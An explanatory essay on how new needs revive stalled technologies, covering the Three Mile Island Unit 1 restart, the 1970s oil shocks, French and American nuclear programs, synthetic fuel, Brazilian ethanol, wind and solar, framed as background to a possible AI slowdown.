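# How New Needs Revive Stalled Technologies, from the 1970s Oil Shocks to a Possible AI Slowdown

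## How new need can restart a stalled technology

A stalled technology is one that people know can work, but whose development or use has stopped or nearly stopped because of rules, cost, opposition or neglect. Many stay stalled, but some come back, often because people need them more, even though the original objections remain. Since the 1970s, events such as oil embargoes, pandemics, cuts in gas supplies and jumps in electricity demand have renewed interest in nuclear reactors, synthetic fuels and vaccines, with very uneven results. If companies or governments choose to limit the pace of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), alone or by agreement, a new need may later end that slowdown too.

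A reactor in Pennsylvania shows how little a technology has to change for new need to restart it. Three Mile Island Unit 1 is a separate plant from neighboring Unit 2, which partly melted down in 1979, and it ran until September 2019. It closed because it was losing money in competition with cheap natural gas and state legislators had balked at a $500 million nuclear rescue (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The owner's closure notice, Exelon Generation's *Three Mile Island Unit 1 To Shut Down By September 30, 2019* (2019), included a plan to start dismantling the cooling towers and other large components in 2074.

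The dismantling may be delayed because the plant's current owner, Constellation (2024), announced in September 2024 that it would restart a reactor "shut down for economic reasons exactly five years ago today". It had signed a 20-year power purchase agreement (a contract to buy a plant's electricity on agreed terms) with Microsoft, which wanted carbon-free power to match the electricity its data centers use.

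The plant had gained a customer, but its reactor was the same and the objection to its waste had, if anything, grown. Constellation has to restore the turbine, the generator, the main transformer and the cooling and control systems, and it needs approval from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*, a status page under the plant's new name, still lists the Babcock & Wilcox pressurized-water reactor that the agency licensed in 1974, with its spent fuel in dry storage. Gettysburg Connection's *Three Mile Island nuclear power plant will reopen* reports that people who opposed the restart in the summer of 2024 called that fuel vulnerable to attack. The country has no permanent place to put it, and licensing of the Yucca Mountain repository stopped in 2010. Auditors for Congress counted about 86,000 metric tons of commercial spent fuel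 at 75 sites in GAO's *Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2021). *Can U.S. Nuclear Waste Management Keep Up With the Nuclear Renaissance*, from the think tank American Action Forum, gives a later figure of more than 95,000 tons at 79 sites.

### Stalls, shocks, revivals and reprieves

A stall in use differs from a plateau in performance. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, examines eleven series of measurements, including land speed, bridge spans and the fuel efficiency of farm tractors. It counts 18 plateaus, identified by eye without statistical tests, which lasted 21 years on average and 53 at the longest. Tractors stopped growing more efficient around 1940, but farmers kept using them. Unit 1, by contrast, closed even though it had produced at maximum capacity 96.3 percent of the time in its last year, by Constellation's figures.

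The possible causes that AI Impacts listed also apply to stalls in a technology's use. They include physical limits, basic designs with no improvement left, changes in fuel prices, regulation, and wartime shifts in research. Greater need can plausibly change the last three, but it cannot change a physical limit.

A shock of need is a change outside the technology, such as an embargo, a pandemic or a jump in demand, that raises the value of having it. A better design is not a shock of need, because it is a change in the technology itself. It can revive a field during a crisis even if the crisis played no part.

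Revival means renewed building or use, not announcements, changed laws or signed contracts, so Unit 1 has not yet revived. In late September 2026, Constellation had an exemption request and three license amendments before the NRC and expected to deliver power in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The title of Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* overstates progress at Unit 1 and two other closed plants, none of which was yet generating. The most advanced, Palisades in Michigan, had loaded its fuel and reached cold shutdown by November 30, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

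A reprieve is much smaller than a revival. It postpones a technology's closure or ban for a short, fixed period without reversing the decision to close or ban it. Life extension is the permission and refurbishment that allow an operating reactor to run past its planned closing date. A reactor restart returns a reactor to service after its owner had shut it down for good.

### What can happen to an objection

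An objection is answered when new evidence or a new design removes it. It is outweighed when it still holds but the benefit now matters more. It is set aside when authorities suspend it for the duration of an emergency, as they may do with the usual standard of evidence for a medicine in a pandemic.

Unit 1 has examples of the first two. After the reactor had sat idle for five years, it was unclear whether the old equipment was still sound. In spring 2024 the owner examined the steam generator tubes for the first time since the shutdown. According to the NRC, the wear it found had not breached the structural and leakage requirements for the reactor's last operating cycle. This evidence partly answers the question. Nobody produced comparable evidence on spent fuel, but Microsoft's contract outweighed that objection, at least for the people who made the decision.

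The regulator granted Palisades a one-time exemption from the ban on refueling a closed reactor and approved the related license changes after separate reviews, rather than setting its rules aside as if in an emergency (NRC, *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption*, 2025).

Whether an objection was answered, outweighed or set aside matters most after the shock has passed. An answered objection stays answered, but an outweighed one regains its force as the benefit shrinks, and one that the authorities set aside returns when the emergency ends, regardless of the benefit. Supporters of a revival have a motive to describe an outweighed objection as answered, so it is worth asking each time which measurement or design change answered it.

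### A simple decision rule

Let B be the benefit that decision-makers expect from a technology, C the cost they still have to pay, and R the weight they give to the objections. The technology goes ahead when

B > C + R.

The numbers in the table are illustrative and measure nothing real.

| Situation | B | C | R | C + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 | Blocked |
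| During the shock | 80 | 40 | 30 | 70 | Goes ahead |
| Shock over, nothing else changed | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 | Stops again |
| Shock over, cost has fallen | 50 | 15 | 30 | 45 | Continues |
| Shock over, new evidence has answered most objections | 50 | 40 | 5 | 45 | Continues |
| Emergency, objections set aside | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 | Goes ahead until the emergency ends |

In the first row, the technology's value (B) exceeds its cost (C), and only the objections block it. For Unit 1 in 2019, C exceeded B even before counting objections. A sudden new need can solve either problem because it raises B.

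After the shock, when B is back at 50, a project survives only if C and R together fall below 50, through either a moderate drop in both or a large drop in one. Cost can fall from 40 to 15 in two ways. Builders may learn to do the job more cheaply, in which case the next plant also costs 15 and the revival can spread. Or they may have already spent 25 of the 40. They can't recover that money by stopping, so only the remaining 15 counts in the decision, and the project survives. But the next plant still costs 40, and with B at 50 nobody starts it. An industry can therefore come out of a crisis with finished plants that run for decades while nobody builds new ones.

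The rule's main weakness is that it treats a society as one person weighing benefits against objections. Microsoft gets the power and Constellation gets the revenue, while people in the surrounding townships live beside the fuel. Their objections count only as far as regulators, courts and legislators take them into account. A statutory ban is blunter still, because no private benefit, however large, can override it until the legislature acts. R is therefore best read as political and legal resistance, and a low R does not prove that the objectors were wrong.

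### Lead time and the length of the shock

B also has to stay high for long enough. Lead time is the time from the decision to proceed to the first useful output. If a shock lasts S years and a project has a lead time of L years, the project serves the need for S − L years, or not at all if L is longer than S. In a three-year shock, extending the life of an existing plant with a one-year lead time helps for two years, while a reactor that takes ten years to build produces nothing before the shock ends.

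A reactor project started during a shock may never be finished. Suppose, again for illustration, that the builders spend the cost of 40 evenly, at 4 a year. If the shock ends after three years, they have spent 12 and have 28 still to pay. B is back at 50 and C + R is 28 + 30 = 58, so under the rule they cancel. Only after five years does the remaining cost drop below 20, which is low enough for the project to survive a return to normal. To produce a reactor, then, a shock has to last more than five years, though not the full ten, or people have to believe for that long that it will last.

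Long contracts are one way around this difficulty. Under Microsoft's 20-year agreement, the plant's income does not depend on demand for data centers, so Microsoft bears the risk that the need is temporary.

Lead times are shorter for technology that already exists. In 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart Unit 1 in 2028, and it has since moved the date up to 2027, so the restart will take about three years if the new date holds. Improvements to running reactors may be quicker. *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* (Krishnan, 2026) reports a plan to get 890 more megawatts from 11 operating units without the delays of new construction, with the first of it arriving as early as 2028. Both dates come from companies with a commercial interest in the projects.

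### Induced innovation and policy windows

Two older bodies of theory deal with parts of this. The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labor, capital and other inputs spurs invention and directs it toward using less of whatever has become expensive. Expensive labor leads to labor-saving machines, and by extension expensive oil should lead to engines that burn less of it and fuels that replace it. Economists call this induced innovation. In terms of the rule, a high B today brings a lower C some years later.

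If Hicks is right, a revival should favor technologies that use less of the scarce resource. Effort should decline when that resource's price falls, though the knowledge already gained remains. His account helps little with R, because price changes do not remove bans or neighbors' objections. His mechanism also depends on somebody facing the price. Hötte and Jee (2022), in *Knowledge for a warmer world*, found that US patents for most climate adaptation technologies did not surge over two decades of growing awareness of climate change, while patents for cutting emissions rose significantly. Even a widely acknowledged need may steer very little invention if few people will pay to meet it.

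In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon studied how health and transportation proposals reached the US federal government's agenda. He described three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop and keep alive, and political events such as elections and changes in national mood. A crisis or a new administration occasionally opens a "policy window", a short period in which advocates can attach their waiting proposal to a current problem.

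Kingdon's work suggests that revivals will go to technologies that are already available and have advocates, even when they fit the problem badly, and that the timing of revivals will follow public attention more than technical merit. This explains well how R can drop suddenly. But Kingdon set out to explain agendas and decisions, not the construction that follows, and a policy window can open and close with a new law passed but no plant built.

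Unit 1 fits neither theory especially well. The restart needs no invention, so induced innovation explains little of it. The nearly intact reactor, with a license that once ran to 2034, was a waiting solution in Kingdon's sense, but a private contract connected it to a problem. Government became involved later, through a $1 billion federal loan that closed in 2025 and as the regulator whose approval the owner still needs.

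Both theories leave out most of what one wants to know about a revival. The historical cases from the oil shocks onward can be compared on three of the missing points: what people built or used, rather than only announced; which objections changed, and whether evidence, a larger benefit or an emergency changed them; and what remained when the need eased, whether working plants, cheaper methods, altered laws or nothing. The last question has no answer yet for Unit 1, because the demand for data-center power has not eased.

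## The 1970s oil shocks: nuclear power and synthetic fuel

Oil became expensive twice in the 1970s and cheap again in 1986, so anyone who wanted to build alternatives had about twelve years to do it. On October 19, 1973, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States because of its aid to Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and began to cut production. A barrel cost $2.90 before the embargo and $11.65 in January 1974, according to Corbett's *Oil Shock of 1973-74*. The producers lifted the embargo that March, but the price stayed high.

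The second shock followed the revolution in Iran, which by January 1979 had taken 4.8 million barrels a day off the market, about 7 percent of world production. The price of oil more than doubled between April 1979 and April 1980. Graefe's *Oil Shock of 1978-79* suggests that fear of further losses, and the hoarding it caused, may have contributed more to the increase than the lost supply did.

The table shows what American refiners paid for a barrel of imported crude, in 2005 dollars. The figures come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Refiner Acquisition Costs, 1968-2011* (2012).

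| Year | Price per barrel (2005 dollars) | |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 12.08 | Last full year before the embargo |
| 1974 | 40.80 | After the first shock |
| 1978 | 36.03 | Before the second shock |
| 1980 | 70.91 | Peak |
| 1985 | 43.80 | Before the collapse |
| 1986 | 22.23 | After the collapse |
| 1998 | 14.07 | Lowest year of the 1990s |

Even in the lull of 1978, oil cost three times as much as in 1972. High prices helped bring about their own fall. By the late 1970s they had drawn out more oil from Mexico, Alaska and elsewhere (Chicago Fed 1986), and Graefe also cites investment in energy conservation and a slowdown in the industrial economies. Anyone who began a slow project because oil was expensive therefore risked finishing it after faster responses had lowered the price.

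### France: the Messmer plan

France had few alternatives to imported oil, which met 70 percent of its energy needs, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*. Britain and West Germany had coal, and Britain knew North Sea oil would start to flow in 1975.

A reactor makes electricity, so it can replace oil only in power stations, or where people switch from oil to electricity. French power stations burned a lot of oil. The Economist's *If nuclear power had taken off* (2020) says they used it to generate most of the country's electricity. That piece is a what-if story that turns to fiction after March 1974, and "most" may be too strong, but France's dependence on oil for electricity explains why an oil shock led the country to order reactors.

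Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government adopted its plan on March 5, 1974. Accounts of the plan's size differ widely. Energy Transition (2015) reports that 44 plants, with 50,000 megawatts of capacity, were to be under construction by 1980, and corrects a figure of 13 then found on Wikipedia. The Economist reports a plan for 80 plants within a decade and 170 by the end of the century. The orders are a more reliable measure of the program's scale. Électricité de France (EDF), the state power company, ordered 16 reactors in 1974, as many as in all previous years combined.

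Messmer announced the plan without public or parliamentary debate, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). There was still a consensus, but it formed inside the ministries and the National Assembly. The Paris School of Economics' *How did France revolutionise its energy mix in the 1970s?* reports that these institutions reduced the environmental question to whether the plants might warm the rivers. EDF's economic calculations left out both the risk of an accident and the management of radioactive waste. Under the decision rule, R was low because the people deciding had hardly counted it, not because anyone had answered the objections or suspended them for a fixed emergency.

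Opposition grew after the first orders. *Plea for Moratorium*, a 1975 newspaper report, says the French press had made fun of the American nuclear controversy, then noticed that France faced the same questions. Journalists asked about accidents, transport risks, homemade bombs and whether the program made economic sense. They also asked how much control France had over reactors licensed from the American firms Westinghouse and General Electric. AI Impacts judges that French protests were large but achieved much less than those in other countries. The Paris School of Economics says the centralized state favored the choice of nuclear power.

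EDF bought reactors in bulk. Its 16 new reactors had a combined output of 14,400 megawatts, or 900 each, while the previous 16 averaged about 560. According to Energy Transition, 40 of the 44 planned plants were to use Westinghouse licenses and four were to be of French design. Standardization let EDF repeat the same work from plant to plant, but France still had cost increases and delays.

By 1983 France had 32 reactors, which supplied nearly 40 percent of its electricity, and was building 27 more, according to *Glut of energy embarrasses France*, a newspaper report from that year. By 2023 nuclear power supplied about 70 percent. The plan gave France less energy independence than promised in its slogans, because the country has never produced much uranium and has imported all of it since about 2000.

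France did have the "glut" described in that headline. The official report behind the Messmer plan forecast that the country would need 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), but it needed only about 430. Global Chance, a critical French account, says that the error was clear by the end of the 1970s, yet the planners kept projecting a huge fleet and EDF kept up the pace of construction until about 1985. The Socialists, who had promised to curb the program, came to power in 1981 but cut new construction only from nine reactors to six over two years. By 1985 EDF had built or ordered 54 of the 58 reactors that eventually made up the fleet.

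Consumption rose from 303 terawatt-hours in 1985 to about 430 in 2000, which absorbed part of the surplus. The French Institut Avant-garde (2026) remarks that governments of the 1980s could count on electricity use growing almost spontaneously. But growth alone does not explain why France kept building after its forecasts had failed. EDF had borrowed abroad with state backing, mostly in the United States, so its lenders did not depend on electricity sales alone for repayment. The government could have stopped building, but no bank or bondholder could force it to.

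### The United States: the shock that cancelled reactors

American nuclear power was booming when the embargo began. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year. The oil shock seemed a reason to order still more, and in Project Independence the Nixon administration envisioned 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. The table, from EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, shows what the utilities did.

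| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 |
| 1985–2003 | 0 | 11 |

By the end of 2003, American utilities had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ever ordered, including all 41 ordered from 1974 to 1978. The oil shock therefore added no reactors to the American fleet through orders placed in those years.

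The main reason was that expensive energy made people use less of it, including electricity. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Nate Hultman, reports that electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year from 1960 to the early 1970s and by around 3 percent after the two shocks. A utility planning ten years ahead needs almost twice its present capacity if demand grows by 7 percent a year, but only about a third more if it grows by 3 percent, which leaves many of the plants on order without customers.

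The surplus soon raised the reserve margin, which is a utility's capacity beyond peak demand as a percentage of that peak. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent. The national figure jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. Many utilities kept building because they expected demand to grow at its old rate again.

Borrowing also became more expensive. To stop inflation, the Federal Reserve raised the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, from 11 percent in August 1979 to a peak of 19 percent in 1981. High interest rates hurt a reactor more than most investments because it earns nothing until it is finished. For example, a dollar borrowed at the start of a ten-year project becomes a debt of $1.63 by the end at 5 percent interest, and $3.11 at 12 percent.

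Construction costs were also climbing. Adjusted for inflation, the cheaper reactors of the late 1960s cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, and those completed just before the Three Mile Island accident cost closer to $2,500, according to Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age*, an opinion essay. The industry caused some of this increase itself. Koomey notes that builders started many reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design complete.

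The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five plants on three sites with three different reactor designs, nearly the reverse of the French method. The effort ended in the second-largest municipal bond default in American history. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put one of the reactors on the cover of a report. The owners had deferred that reactor indefinitely when it was 60 percent complete and had already cost $2.1 billion. OTA concluded that nuclear power was "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

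Under the simple rule, a project that far along ought to survive a return to normal. But for an American utility with too much capacity, the benefit of finishing a plant was lower than before the shock, and the remaining work could keep getting more expensive. *Nuclear plant cancellations: costs and consequences*, an article in the journal *Energy*, found that most of the loss from cancelled plants fell on electricity customers and taxpayers, who had little or no say in the planning.

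Utilities did finish many of the reactors they had ordered before the shock. The number with operating licenses rose from 42 at the end of 1973 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 4.5 to 19 percent. The net gain of 70 reactors is larger than the French fleet of 58. American nuclear output grew fast even as the industry lost its prospects for further growth, so a count of operating plants would not have shown the stall for over a decade.

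### Regulation, falling demand and Three Mile Island

Many people blame the stall on the partial meltdown of Three Mile Island Unit 2 on March 28, 1979. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) defend a version of this explanation in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They used other countries' construction records to estimate how the American fleet would have grown without the accident, and put the loss at about 200 reactors. They also note that utilities abandoned 32 reactors mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

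Both findings deserve weight, but this kind of estimate tends to count the effects of anything else that set the United States apart after 1979 as effects of the accident. Interest rates peaked, for example, and a 1978 law had opened power generation to competitors, which moved the risk of a failed plant from captive customers to investors. Poberejsky and Gex concede that demand was growing too slowly for the planned expansion and that cost overruns had begun before the accident.

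Hultman and Koomey (2013) reply that 40 percent of all cancellations came before the accident. EIA's yearly figures are consistent with this, with 53 of the 124 cancellations made by the end of 1978. But another 60 came from 1979 to 1984, so the cancellation figures can support either side. Orders are better evidence, because the 1979 accident cannot have caused their fall from 28 in 1974 to four in 1975.

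Regulation could have caused the drop in orders, since much of it came earlier. AI Impacts argues that increasingly strict safety rules, especially those that changed during construction, made new plants unaffordable. By its figures, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Palladium's essay dates the turning point to 1971, when a court decision required the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, to examine the environmental effects of every plant. The commission suspended licensing while it rewrote its procedures. But utilities placed 80 orders in the two years after the decision, so it can hardly have deterred them immediately, though they may not yet have known how much it would cost them.

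Long construction times are only partial evidence against the regulator, because a utility that does not need the power yet has a reason to build slowly. Koomey and Victor Gilinsky, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the time, both regard slower demand growth as one of the main causes of the longer schedules. Regulation that lengthened construction also made errors about demand more expensive, because a plant that takes ten years to finish, rather than five, depends on a forecast of demand ten years ahead.

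Government reports of the period named both causes. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) found five main reasons why utilities had cancelled or delayed power plants of all kinds, starting with the sharp drop in demand growth, then financing, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, the acceptability of nuclear power, and construction problems. EIA's *Nuclear plant cancellations* (1983) also cited demand, finance and regulation, and warned that more plants were at risk for similar reasons.

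Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone will ever divide the blame exactly. Falling demand best fits the timing of the collapse in orders, and it explains why utilities had too much capacity of every type. The accident and the rules that followed it probably matter more in explaining why utilities abandoned half-built plants in the early 1980s, and they may also have helped discourage new orders later. In the rule's terms, B fell first, and C and R then rose so high that a modest recovery in demand would not have been enough to revive orders.

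### Fuel from coal and oil shale

Unlike nuclear reactors, synthetic fuel plants could supply fuel for cars, and the chemistry was no obstacle. Steam and oxygen turn hot coal into a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which a catalyst converts into liquid fuel. Oil shale contains kerogen, a solid organic material that releases oil when heated. But both processes need large plants and a great deal of mined coal or shale, and the product has to compete with ordinary crude oil.

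The price series shows how hard that competition would have been. Suppose a plant needs $50 a barrel, in 2005 dollars, to cover all its costs and takes five years to build. Both numbers are illustrative. At the 1974 price of $40.80, nobody would build it. In 1980, at $70.91, it looks very profitable, so its owners begin. It opens in 1985, when oil is at $43.80. The price falls to $22.23 a year later, and the yearly average does not pass $50 again until 2006. To sell fuel in the profitable years from 1980 to 1983, the owners would have had to start by 1975, when oil was still too cheap to justify the plant.

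A fall in the oil price can close even a finished plant. If $30 of the $50 goes on mining, heating and processing each barrel, the owners can keep running at the 1985 price and recover part of what they spent on construction. At the 1986 price, they lose almost $8 on every barrel and do better to close. A reactor is much less exposed to this risk because fuel makes up only a few percent of its total cost, so a finished one is usually worth running. This is why France's reactors could keep running after oil became cheap.

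A government could keep the plant open by guaranteeing the $50. For a plant producing 50,000 barrels a day, the guarantee would have cost about $500 million in 1986 alone. A country that fears losing access to imported oil might consider this a fair price for security, because the world price does not reflect what the fuel would be worth to it in an embargo. The payment becomes harder to defend each year that the country can buy all the crude it wants. A guarantee is also worth much less to a builder if the legislature can withdraw it. Smaller projects, such as wind turbines, solar panels and ethanol distilleries, can start and stop with less at stake.

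### Commitments that outlast the price

Oil stayed above $36 a barrel from 1974 through 1985. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the quickest American reactors took about five years to build. At that speed, a reactor ordered in 1974 would have opened with about seven years of expensive oil ahead, and one ordered in 1980 with about a year. Although few shocks last longer, this one was too short for a plant begun at its peak.

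A large plant that takes years to build therefore needs either a shortage that outlasts construction or a backer committed to paying after the shortage ends. France had such backers in its government and EDF, which carried on through a recession, a change of ruling party and a forecast that turned out 75 percent too high. American utilities had neither a lasting shortage nor a committed backer, because their need for new plants shrank soon after the oil price rose, and they had to justify each unfinished reactor to lenders and state regulators as costs climbed.

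The French arrangement worked because it was hard to reverse, but this was also its main fault. The state committed to the program before the public had discussed it, and kept building more capacity than customers needed. If electricity use had stopped growing in the 1980s, continuing to build would have left France with a much larger and more expensive surplus, and still no settled plan for its nuclear waste.

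## The 1970s oil shocks: ethanol, wind and solar

A country could build distilleries, wind turbines and solar panels quickly enough to benefit even if it started after oil became expensive. All three technologies already existed. Brazil had required some ethanol in its gasoline since 1931, a Danish engineer ran a grid-connected turbine in the 1950s, and solar cells had powered satellites since 1958. Cheap oil had kept all three from being widely used on Earth, and oil became cheap again in 1986.

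### Brazil: ethanol from sugarcane

When the embargo began, Brazil imported about 80 percent of its oil. Its oil bill rose from $1.4 billion in 1971–1973 to $8.6 billion in 1974–1976 (Tonelli, Melo and colleagues, *Proálcool, 50 anos de história*, 2025). Then the price of sugar, the country's top export, fell from 65 cents a pound in November 1974 to 13 cents the following June. Mills that had borrowed to expand needed another use for their cane.

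Some producers had seen the opportunity early. In April 1974 the Biagi family of São Paulo state won government financing meant for modernizing sugar production and put the largest share of it into a distillery. The same month, they contributed to an anonymous report that urged the government to finance ethanol on a large scale.

Brazil's President Ernesto Geisel created the National Alcohol Program (Proálcool) in November 1975. The program offered low-interest loans for distilleries and farm equipment, made the state the only buyer of the ethanol, and aimed for gasoline containing 20 percent ethanol. Ordinary engines could burn that blend if the ethanol was anhydrous, meaning almost free of water. Because many sugar mills already had distilleries with spare capacity, output more than doubled in two years. It rose from about half a billion liters at the start to more than the target of three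 billion by the 1979/80 harvest.

Blending could replace only about a fifth of the gasoline, so after the second oil shock Brazil turned to cars that ran on ethanol alone. These used hydrous ethanol, which contains about 5 percent water and is cheaper to make. In September 1979 the carmakers agreed to build 250,000 of them over the next year. Early models corroded and would not start on cool mornings, and buyers lost confidence when the government briefly suspended the program in 1981. The government won them back in 1983 with tax cuts and a promise that ethanol would cost no more than 59 percent as much as gasoline. Drivers saved money at that price, because a liter of ethanol takes a car roughly 70 percent as far as a liter of gasoline.

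Ethanol-only models made up 27.1 percent of newly registered cars and light commercial vehicles in 1980, 92.2 percent in 1985 and 2.5 percent in 1995.

Cheap oil weakened the case for the program just as Brazil was struggling with debt and inflation. Investment in Proálcool fell from $5.4 billion in 1980–1985 to about $0.5 billion over the next ten years, according to figures that Tonelli and colleagues cite. Sugar prices had also recovered, so many mills used their cane to make sugar for export instead of ethanol. Droughts reduced the harvest, and in 1989 ethanol ran short, leaving drivers of ethanol-only cars with no other fuel they could use. The Los Angeles Times (2005) attributes the loss of buyers partly to low gasoline prices, but sales of ethanol cars stayed low even when ethanol was relatively cheap, because buyers no longer trusted that they could get it.

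The blend survived because drivers could use it without changing anything. In 2003 Brazil used the equivalent of 5.1 billion liters of gasoline in anhydrous ethanol, the kind used in the blend, and 2.3 billion in hydrous ethanol, so the blend made up over two-thirds of demand. But ethanol production shrank by 4.5 percent a year between the 1996/97 and 2002/03 harvests, and the government removed its last price controls and subsidies in 1999.

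In 2003 Volkswagen introduced a flex-fuel car, which runs on gasoline, ethanol or any mixture of them. Flex-fuel models rose from 3 percent of new cars that year to 82 percent in 2006. Concern about ethanol shortages had ruined the ethanol-only car, but flex-fuel owners could use gasoline during a shortage.

It also let drivers switch to gasoline whenever that was the better buy, so in Brazil's second ethanol revival, producers had to compete for each fill-up. Use of hydrous ethanol fell from 11.5 billion liters of gasoline equivalent in 2009 to 6.9 billion in 2012. Tonelli and colleagues attribute the industry's troubles in those years partly to government controls that held down fuel prices.

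### Wind: Danish workshops and Californian tax credits

The Danish wind industry began in small workshops. Winds of Change, a history of the early machines, describes how Svend Adolphsen, an electrician and mechanic, received a set of blades for a prototype in November 1977 and later produced an 11-kilowatt turbine in series. Another early model, a 10-kilowatt turbine, had a production run of 34.

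Such makers started from a design that already worked, the simple, sturdy turbine Johannes Juul had built at Gedser in the 1950s. It ran for about a decade before cheap oil ended interest in it. According to Wind-Works' *IV. European Experience*, all commercial turbines descend from Juul's approach, while many German and American engineers followed a more sophisticated rival design. From 1975 to 1988 the US government spent 20 times as much on wind research as Denmark did, yet the Danes ended up with better turbines and most of the world market, including California. Karnøe's *Technological innovation and industrial organization in the danish wind industry* attributes this to bottom-up learning by makers of farm machinery, whereas the aerospace industry led the American effort.

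Several Danish institutions supported that learning. A test station at Risø inspected turbines, and buyers could get a government subsidy only for turbines it had approved. One workshop of three people built its prototype piece by piece and drew the plans afterward. Risø's inspectors told them which bearing housing would slip and which plate was too weak for the load.

Neighbors formed cooperatives to buy turbines, and utilities bought the power at a price tied to electricity rates. Owners therefore earned money only when their turbine ran, and they often lived close enough to its maker to complain in person. Even in the mid-2000s, cooperatives and individual farmers owned more than 80 percent of Danish turbines, according to *Denmark Leads the World in Wind Power*.

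In California, subsidies rewarded investors mainly for buying wind turbines. Federal and state tax credits together could return close to half the price of a turbine, however little electricity it produced, and many investors were high-income professionals seeking to reduce their taxes. The state also offered wind farms power contracts with prices guaranteed for ten years, based on forecasts that oil and gas prices would keep rising. EIA's *Wind Energy Developments* (1999) reports that the boom created 900 megawatts of capacity by 1985, as much on paper as one of France's new reactors. In the early 1980s the United States had 95 percent of the world's wind capacity.

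Much of it worked badly. Some Californian projects produced only 5 or 10 percent of what they would have at full power all year, a measure called the capacity factor. Wind-Works' *Mystery Wind Turbines of the Salinas Valley Wind Rush* describes one that yielded only 280 kilowatt-hours per square meter swept by the blades in its best year, largely because the developers had chosen a poor site. A respectable yield was 500, and the large fleet of the American company US Windpower achieved 800.

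Some foreign machines also failed. Blades fell off turbines made by the Scottish firm Howden, and its 15-meter machines did not run at all in 1986. Even some Danish turbines did poorly. Wind-Works' *Photos of Windane Wind Turbines* records that a developer installed 21 Danish Windane turbines in the Tehachapi Pass in 1986, and that only 14 remained a year later, with a capacity factor of 10 percent.

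The federal credits expired at the end of 1985 and California's soon after, and then the oil price fell. EIA adds that gas became cheaper than forecast, turbines improved less than expected, and environmental groups that developers had counted on objected to the noise, the spoiled views and the dead birds. Existing contracts kept the better wind farms in business but gave developers little reason to build more. From 1992 to 1997 the United States retired more wind capacity than it added, and its share of world capacity fell to 22 percent.

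The bust hurt Danish makers badly because California had been their largest market. The industry survived, though not every firm did. Vestas, one of the biggest, suspended payments to its creditors in 1986 and restarted the next year as a smaller company that made only turbines.

The Danish wind industry survived partly because it still had customers at home. Danish cooperatives and farmers could keep buying turbines because the price they received for their electricity did not fall with the price of oil, and Danish utilities had agreed in 1985 to build 100 megawatts of wind capacity. The better machines had also been tested successfully in California at American taxpayers' expense. Denmark alone was probably too small to support the industry for long, but by 1990 Germany, the Netherlands and India also had significant wind capacity. In 1997 Germany added 394 megawatts and Denmark added 204.

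### Solar cells: a small market at a high price

Solar cells were much further from competing with oil. In 2019 dollars, solar panels cost roughly $100 per watt of capacity in 1976, around $10 in the late 1980s, around $5 in 2000 and less than 40 cents in 2019. A watt of panel in a sunny place produces perhaps 30 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. At the late-1980s price of $10 a watt, the panel alone cost about 33 cents per kilowatt-hour, well above what American households paid for grid power.

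After the embargo, the US government paid for research on cheaper solar cells and bought panels in batches, each with tougher technical requirements than the last. The Reagan administration cut federal spending on solar cells by about two-thirds in the early 1980s, before oil became cheap. Manufacturers then depended more on customers without access to grid power.

Navigation buoys, offshore platforms, telephone relay stations and remote water pumps all needed a little electricity in places that were expensive to reach. At $20 a watt, a 50-watt panel cost $1,000, but that could be less than the cost of a few boat trips to replace batteries. Japanese companies also put tiny cells into pocket calculators, where the price per watt hardly mattered.

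These markets were small, but so was the industry, and that made progress cheap. Over several decades, the price of panels fell by about 20 percent each time the total number ever produced doubled. Economists call such a relationship a learning curve. If P is the starting price and n the number of doublings, the new price is

P × 0.8ⁿ.

After ten doublings of total production, a price of $100 falls to about $10.70. Ten doublings multiply production by 1,024, but the world had made only about 0.3 megawatts of panels for use on the ground by 1976, so the total would reach only about 300 megawatts, a third of the capacity of one French reactor. Even if buyers paid the price at the start of each doubling until that doubling was complete, all ten would cost them about $5.5 billion, and many of those buyers wanted the panels anyway.

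The curve is a pattern in past prices and does not show that production caused the whole decline. Research and cheaper silicon also helped, and either might have lowered the price even with fewer sales. But makers probably would not have improved their factories without customers.

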